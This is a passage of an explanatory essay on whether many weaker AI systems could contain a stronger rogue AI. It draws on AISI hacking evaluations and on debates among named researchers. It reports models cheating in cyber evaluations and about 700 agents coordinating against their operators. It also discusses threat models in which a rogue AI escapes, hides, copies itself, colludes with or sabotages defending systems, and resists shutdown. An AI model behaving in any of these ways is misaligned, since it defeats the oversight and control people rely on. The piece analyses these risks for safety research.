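Each attempt also needs enough tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Ten copies with 10 million tokens each would therefore have been a poor substitute for one run with 100 million. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's.

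DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short, self-contained hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But on The Last Ones, a longer task, it did not get as far as the older Sonnet 4.5. A full run cost only $1.19, so a defender could afford about 70 runs for the price of one Opus run, but 70 runs that all stall early would not complete the attack. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was bad at carrying out a long plan.

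### Returns that rise with quality

The tenfold estimate assumes that an older model keeps gaining from extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company, reported that models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets than newer ones did. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

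*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the pattern more fully. Its cyber data cover ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), on 71 short hacking tasks. Each model made five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens. The paper calculated how much each model's success rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the point where that model solved 5% of the tasks.

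They then compared these gains with release dates, using a rank correlation that is 1 if newer models always gain more and 0 if release date makes no difference. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking tasks, 0.60 on research-level maths and on command-line tasks, 0.20 on software bugs, and close to zero on medical questions and a broad exam of expert knowledge. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

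If newer models gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, giving both sides the same increase widens the gap. For example, if a newer model gained 6 steps per tenfold increase and an older one gained 4, the gap would grow by 2 steps each time both budgets increased tenfold.

| Tokens for each model | Steps, newer model | Steps, older model | Tokens the older model needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
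| 10 million | 10 | 6 | 10 times as many |
| 100 million | 16 | 10 | 32 times as many |
| 1 billion | 22 | 14 | 100 times as many |

As the newer model's computing budget grows, an older model needs a larger multiple of that budget to match it, as old versions of Stockfish did. Defenders using an older model with a fixed advantage in computing, say 30 to 1, could therefore match the newer model at small budgets but fall behind at large ones.

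The gap can't widen forever. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. Three of the other four models that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including Opus 4.6, were still improving, so a larger budget might have brought them closer. The fourth and oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had also levelled off, but at a much lower point, and more tokens probably wouldn't have helped it much.

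#### How much the gap widens

The size of the effect depends on how one measures the gap. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best current models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

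The difference grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, which sounds dramatic. As a ratio, it grew only from 3 to 3.5. If the weaker model's horizon grows steadily with its budget, it needs about 6 times as many tokens to match the stronger model at the small budget and about 8 times as many at the large one. (The second figure is another extrapolation, to about 400 million tokens.)

AISI's fitted trend suggests a larger effect. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale at the larger budget. Two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 4 at the small budget would therefore differ by a factor of about 9 at the large one. But AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more.

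#### What extra tokens can replace

McFadyen and colleagues also divided the progress between generations into three parts, which matter differently for anyone trying to replace quality with quantity. On the hacking tasks, their estimates for the year from the oldest model to the newest, at average difficulty, were:

- Efficiency: the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens on tasks it could solve. An older model can make up for this with four times the tokens.
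- Reliability: on tasks a model could solve, its success rate per attempt rose by about 22 percentage points. An older model can make up for this by trying again.
- Reach: the chance that a model could solve a given task at least twice in its five attempts rose by about 49 points. Extra tokens may not make up for this at all.

Across most of the benchmarks, reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, which is a reason to keep older models available even when a better one exists.

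On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget usually helped, but it helped newer models less than older ones and made some newer models worse at maths. Defenders with older models might therefore do better with restarts than the rise in returns suggests, provided that they can recognise a success and each attempt is long enough to reach one.

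### A harder network

By late 2026, The Last Ones was too easy a test to distinguish between the best models. AISI had spent five months building a better-protected network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through.

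GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs (a twelfth stopped because of an infrastructure problem). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The news coverage doesn't mention Sol's budget or number of attempts, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give its failures.

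Both Astra models always succeeded, so their costs can be compared directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The older model therefore needed about 2.5 times as much money for the same result. The results don't allow this comparison for Sol, which is one version older than GPT-6 Astra.

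AISI designed both networks, so a second tester's results are useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time in Irregular's own multi-stage attack scenarios, and Sol 27%. If attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, about three attempts by Sol would match one by Astra. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, the same calculation gives between two and seven attempts, depending on the difficulty level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. A few extra attempts therefore seem enough for Sol to match Astra in most of Irregular's tests, but not in AISI's.

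The scores may be somewhat inaccurate. A configuration error in Zero Energy let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A larger problem is that nobody was defending these networks. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Extra tokens therefore cost an attacker only money. In a defended network, a weaker attacker that needs more tokens would probably also take more time and more actions, any of which could expose it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A security team could use the extra 27 hours to notice the intruder and disconnect the machines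 it had reached.

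## The argument about a stronger rogue AI

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. The rogue AI debate is mostly about whether defenders with weaker systems could stop a stronger one, and no experiment has tested that directly. The best-known arguments rest on general principles, and most predate the cyber comparisons of 2026.

### A specialist built to stop it

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks defensive AI systems would beat rogue ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who writes about AI risk, quotes a passage in which LeCun imagines that somebody builds a malevolent general AI. LeCun argues that everyone else would then only have to build a narrow AI whose sole purpose is to destroy it. With equal computing power, he argues, the narrow system would win because it would devote all its resources to that goal, while the general one would have to use some of its resources to take over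 the world.

LeCun labeled the passage as not really serious, but he has also made the point in earnest. In a 2019 discussion, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he compared defensive AI systems to a police force with authority only over other AI systems.

The defeat of KataGo supports part of this argument, since a program trained only to beat KataGo did so despite being a poor Go player. But that program could train against a copy of KataGo, and KataGo had to play the games, whereas a rogue AI could hide. If the rogue AI also used hacking, persuasion and money, a system able to counter all of these would no longer be very narrow.

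In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, recalls many debates with LeCun, a friend whose views on some of these issues differ greatly from his own. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio agrees that somebody might build a rogue AI on purpose. One or a few people could do it once the method is public and the hardware is cheap enough.

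But he thinks a rogue AI could also arise by accident, because a system given a goal works out its own intermediate steps. For example, a military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer systems might decide it needs more data first and treat people as obstacles to getting it.

If Bengio is right, defenders may have to beat more than one rogue AI. A defence that has a 95% chance of containing each one has only a 36% chance of containing 20 in a row.

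### Copying the rogue AI's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the most precise argument that many weaker AI systems can offset a stronger one. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources such as money and computing power, which people can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

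Suppose a rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI systems control the other 99%. In an argument that Christiano takes from Jessica Taylor, the people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI. If every group can do what the rogue AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence as the rogue AI, which should therefore keep only about 1% of the total.

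The name of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof shows that the second player has no winning strategy, but it doesn't provide a strategy for the first player, and the assumption likewise doesn't provide one for defenders.

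The symmetry also requires each group to use its resources as well as the rogue AI does, which defenders with only older models can't do. How much this matters depends on the gap in effectiveness. Suppose influence is shared in proportion to resources multiplied by effectiveness. If defenders hold 99% of the resources but are a tenth as effective, they still have about 91% of the influence. If they are a hundredth as effective, they have about half, and if they are a thousandth as effective, they have about 9%.

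Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in a comment on the post that people may be unable to copy an AI's subtle strategies because they don't understand them. Christiano answered that people's own AI would understand the strategies. It would learn from an even smarter AI which resources are useful, and its owners would only have to ask it to acquire flexible influence and leave them in control. But this answer assumes that the defenders have an aligned AI about as capable as the rogue one.

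Even with equal abilities, the side with more to lose may give in. Suppose the defenders can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives them a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If they pass, the rogue AI has the same options, and if it passes too, each side has an even chance of winning.

Say that the defenders value winning at 3, living under the AI's rule at 2 and destruction at 0, while the AI cares only about winning. The AI would press the button, because 60% is better than 50%. For the defenders, passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. They surrender immediately, although both sides had the same button. (This only works if they expect to survive surrender, which many people who worry about rogue AI would not.)

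### The second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes an argument that doesn't depend on the AI systems being equally capable. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

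Buterin estimates that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says it would stop even measles. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so the low end of his range would not stop it, though a factor of 18 would be just about enough. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles.

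But Buterin doesn't claim the defenders would win outright. He thinks an AI that already has a comfortable position might decide not to attack if there were a good chance the attack would partly fail. That seems plausible for an AI that loses little by waiting, but less plausible for one that expects people to shut it down.

Buterin is more optimistic about software. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, it would find many flaws at first. If good bug finders are available to everyone, though, developers can find the flaws before they release the code. This works only if the attacker's tools find few flaws that the defenders' tools miss. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI, slightly weaker than the manipulator, to analyse what they read and hear.

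All of this holds only if the rogue AI doesn't control every police force and army, can't hack every country's defences at once, and doesn't persuade people that they needn't defend themselves. Buterin also accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore argues that a small gap is survivable, and he wants to keep it small by spreading the technology.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular attack, but doubts that it could win the war. Even if France had a power grid that nobody could hack, he argues, it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can think of and prepare for.

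### What would the weaker systems do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, grants that people might get fairly weak AI systems not to conspire against their owners. But he asks what those systems would then do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Even thousands of safe assistants wouldn't help unless someone could use them to prevent that.

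Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, answered that weaker systems could help defenders prepare. These systems can still be excellent at limited tasks, such as designing equipment, planning, and playing attacker and defender in exercises. Defenders could use them to build physical and digital protection before a dangerous AI exists, and to limit the resources it could later seize. In this version of the argument, having many systems helps mostly because the defenders act first. A small example is using a model to find software flaws before anyone attacks.

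It is less clear whether people would use the time. Replying to Buterin's argument in 2025, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI chatbots. This is a single and rather unusual example of a slow response, but it shows that people can have capable models without having the right defence ready.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, has described losing a role-playing exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The participants included well-known AI experts and former officials. The AI in the exercise openly went rogue, and the players shut down AI systems all over the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

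This is weak evidence, because the result was the players' own opinion of what would have happened. It also didn't test whether many weaker AI systems can offset a stronger one, since the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Krueger thinks switching them off hurt the players. But he also worries about the alternative, in which people can win only by handing the whole defence to AI systems that act too fast for anyone to supervise.

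### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who studied air warfare during the First World War, proposed two answers to the old military question of how many weaker units it takes to beat a stronger one.

His square law applies when every unit can attack any enemy unit. Let S be the number of strong units and W the number of weak ones, and let each strong unit destroy enemies k times as fast as a weak one does. With time measured in suitable units, the losses are

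dW/dt = −k·S and dS/dt = −W

While the sides fight, k·S² − W² stays constant, so they are evenly matched when W² = k·S². If k is 100, 10 weak units balance one strong unit, and 20 would beat it with about 17 left. A group's size counts twice because a larger group does more damage and takes longer to wear down.

The linear law applies when units fight one-on-one, or when they fire blindly into an area, so that a larger group also gets hit more often. A side's strength is then proportional to its numbers, so the sides are evenly matched when W = k·S, and it takes 100 weak units to balance the strong one.

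The difference is mostly whether the weaker side can fight together. Under the square law's equations, a group of m weak units removes m² of the strong unit's 100 points of fighting strength. Ten units together remove all 100 points. If they arrive in groups of five, each group removes 25 points, so the weaker side needs four groups, or 20 units. If they arrive one at a time, it needs 100 units. A rogue AI that could deal with companies and governments one at a time would therefore need a much smaller advantage than one that had to face them all at once.

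The measured exchange rates can't go directly into these formulas, because k describes how fast each side disables the other. The estimate that about 160 attempts by Opus 4.6 equal one by Mythos Preview instead describes how often each model finishes an exploit.

Attrition may also be the wrong model. Both laws assume that the sides can damage each other from the start and that losses build up gradually. An undetected AI takes no losses. If the defenders' models cannot detect its method of attack, their rate of damage is zero, and adding more of them does not offset it.

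A surprise attack might also decide the conflict before the defenders' greater numbers matter. The defenders can't easily copy that strategy, because they can't strike first at an enemy they don't know about. But they too could end the conflict with a single act if the rogue AI runs in only one data centre, because cutting the power stops it, however intelligent it is.

### Stealing coins

Gianluca Calcagni, an IT consultant with a degree in mathematics, has proposed a game that compares many simple AIs with one advanced AI. They steal coins from each other, and a player who has none left loses. Each of N simple AIs has a probability p of stealing one coin per turn, while the advanced AI has a probability q of stealing C coins. On average, the simple AIs steal

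N·p

coins and the advanced AI steals

C·q

so the two sides are equal when N = C·q/p. If each simple AI succeeds 10% of the time, and the advanced AI has an 80% chance of stealing 50 coins, 400 simple AIs match it at 40 coins per turn.

Two sides with the same average gain can have very different chances of a quick win. If each side starts with 50 coins, the advanced AI has an 80% chance of taking everything in its first turn. The 400 simple AIs nearly always steal between 28 and 52 coins, and have only about a 6% chance of reaching 50. Calcagni recognises this difference and calls the sudden win a blitzkrieg. The simple AIs are better at steady pressure on many targets at once. He concludes that neither approach is always better and that a mixture may be best.

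The conclusion depends heavily on the rules. No information is hidden, and the players notice every attempted theft. Calcagni says that hidden information would help advanced AIs, because they could set complicated traps, but that large numbers of simple AIs would still be useful as scouts. He leaves out the cost of running the AIs and treats each simple AI's success as independent of the others', which probably wouldn't be true of copies of one model.

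Calcagni's rule that AIs working together can add up their Elo ratings makes cooperation far too powerful. For example, two chess players rated 1500 would count as one rated 3000, better than any human player in history. Elo ratings can't be added because only the difference between two ratings is meaningful.

### Holding every point

Losing a coin in Calcagni's game is a small loss, but real defenders may have to protect hundreds of places where a single break-in would be a disaster. If each of 300 such places has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only about 5%. For a 95% chance of no breach, each place would need about a 99.98% chance of holding.

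Extra systems can provide that reliability if they fail independently. If a second system stops 99% of the attacks that get past the first, each point holds 99.99% of the time, and all 300 hold 97% of the time. Two copies of the same model would do worse. If a tenth of the attacks that get past the first copy also get past the second, each point holds 99.9% of the time, and all 300 hold 74% of the time. Adding more copies wouldn't help against an attack that works on all of them.

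The attacker has a similar problem if it has to stay hidden. An intruder with a 95% chance of going unnoticed at each step has only a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps of AISI's network attack undetected. Many weak monitors could be valuable even if they can't block anything, as long as somebody acts on the alarm in time. A stronger AI would be better at avoiding alarms, so its chance of going unnoticed at each step would be higher.

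Also, not every breach is fatal. The 5% figure matters most where one success is irreversible, such as the release of a disease or the theft of the defenders' own model. An intruder who breaks into one hospital does serious harm but doesn't win. Defenders can reduce the number of points that must never be breached by disconnecting systems, keeping backups and requiring several approvals for dangerous actions. This could be a better use of a large workforce of weaker models than guarding all 300.

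### Copies on both sides

The defenders' advantage in numbers may not last. Bengio points out that an AI on one computer could copy itself to any others it can access, and that the copies could pool everything they learn, which human groups can't do. A single rogue AI could therefore become more capable than the defenders and also outnumber them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems acting together could defeat humanity through numbers alone, even if each is only about as capable as a person. Using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

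An AI that had just escaped would start with far less. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit people to rent servers for it or deceive them into doing so, earn money by trading, or take over a company's servers while making everything look normal. He also thinks the situation could be worse if people ran few AI systems, since a rogue one would have less competition for servers.

Lanchester's laws give a rough estimate of how much computing the rogue AI would need. Assume again that one strong unit is worth 100, and that it uses as much computing as five weak ones. Under the square law, the defenders need 10 weak copies for each strong one, or twice the rogue AI's computing. Under the linear law, they need 100, or 20 times its computing. The rogue AI therefore matches the defenders when it controls a third of all the computing under the square law, or slightly less than 5% under the linear law.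 If this is even roughly right, keeping the rogue AI away from data centres matters more than the exact number of defending models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so this was not an attempt to seize power. But it shows that many agents can coordinate against the wishes of the people running them.

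The defenders' own models might also help the rogue AI. Demski pointed out, in response to Buterin's argument, that the defensive technology in *AI 2027* would come from AI systems allied with the rogue one, which could do the work badly. Kokotajlo thinks people would struggle to notice, because a company can fund many impressive safety projects and leave out the ones that matter.

Yudkowsky expects that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if all of them gained from it. Drexler disagrees. He thinks developers can make a conspiracy much harder by using systems with different training and opposing roles, such as designer and auditor, and by limiting what they can tell each other.

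Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's argument, suggested that people could offer a deal to any AI that informs on the others. When someone else there imagined a misaligned AI making a deal with humanity, Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence. This objection has less force for older models, which are weaker and have a longer record of use. Weaker systems therefore have an advantage for defenders that a comparison of abilities leaves out.

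### A gap of six months

Much of the disagreement is about how far behind the defenders would be. Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that he fears a friendly AI six months behind a rogue one would lose during a period of very rapid progress. The stronger AI might think of something the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that.

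Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because building factories, robots and other physical infrastructure takes years. That could be right if the rogue AI first needs an industrial base, but six months would matter a great deal if it can win by hacking or persuasion.

A six-month delay can also mean very different gaps in ability. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that the ratio between two AI systems' abilities stays the same if both grow exponentially. If ability doubles every six months, a system six months behind is always half as capable. But if the growth rate itself keeps rising, the same delay produces an ever larger ratio.

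For instance, suppose the leader's ability is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of months left until some future date, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. Two years before that date, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the rival. Six months before it, the leader is twice as capable, and one month before it, seven times as capable. No real system could follow this curve to the end, since it goes to infinity. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies the available computing power by 100, which the leader could use to make the next discoveries before anyone else.

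More computing power might not close a gap that grows like this. In AISI's hacking tests, newer models also gained more from each increase in budget, so a fixed advantage in computing power could help less over time.

However, an escaped AI would not necessarily keep improving at the leader's pace. Training a better model takes a lot of computing power, and most of it would still belong to the defenders. If the rogue AI couldn't get enough, the companies' next model might overtake it within months, and the defenders would only have to hold out until then. But that next model would be at least as capable as the escaped one, and if the companies trained it in much the same way, they would have little reason to trust it.
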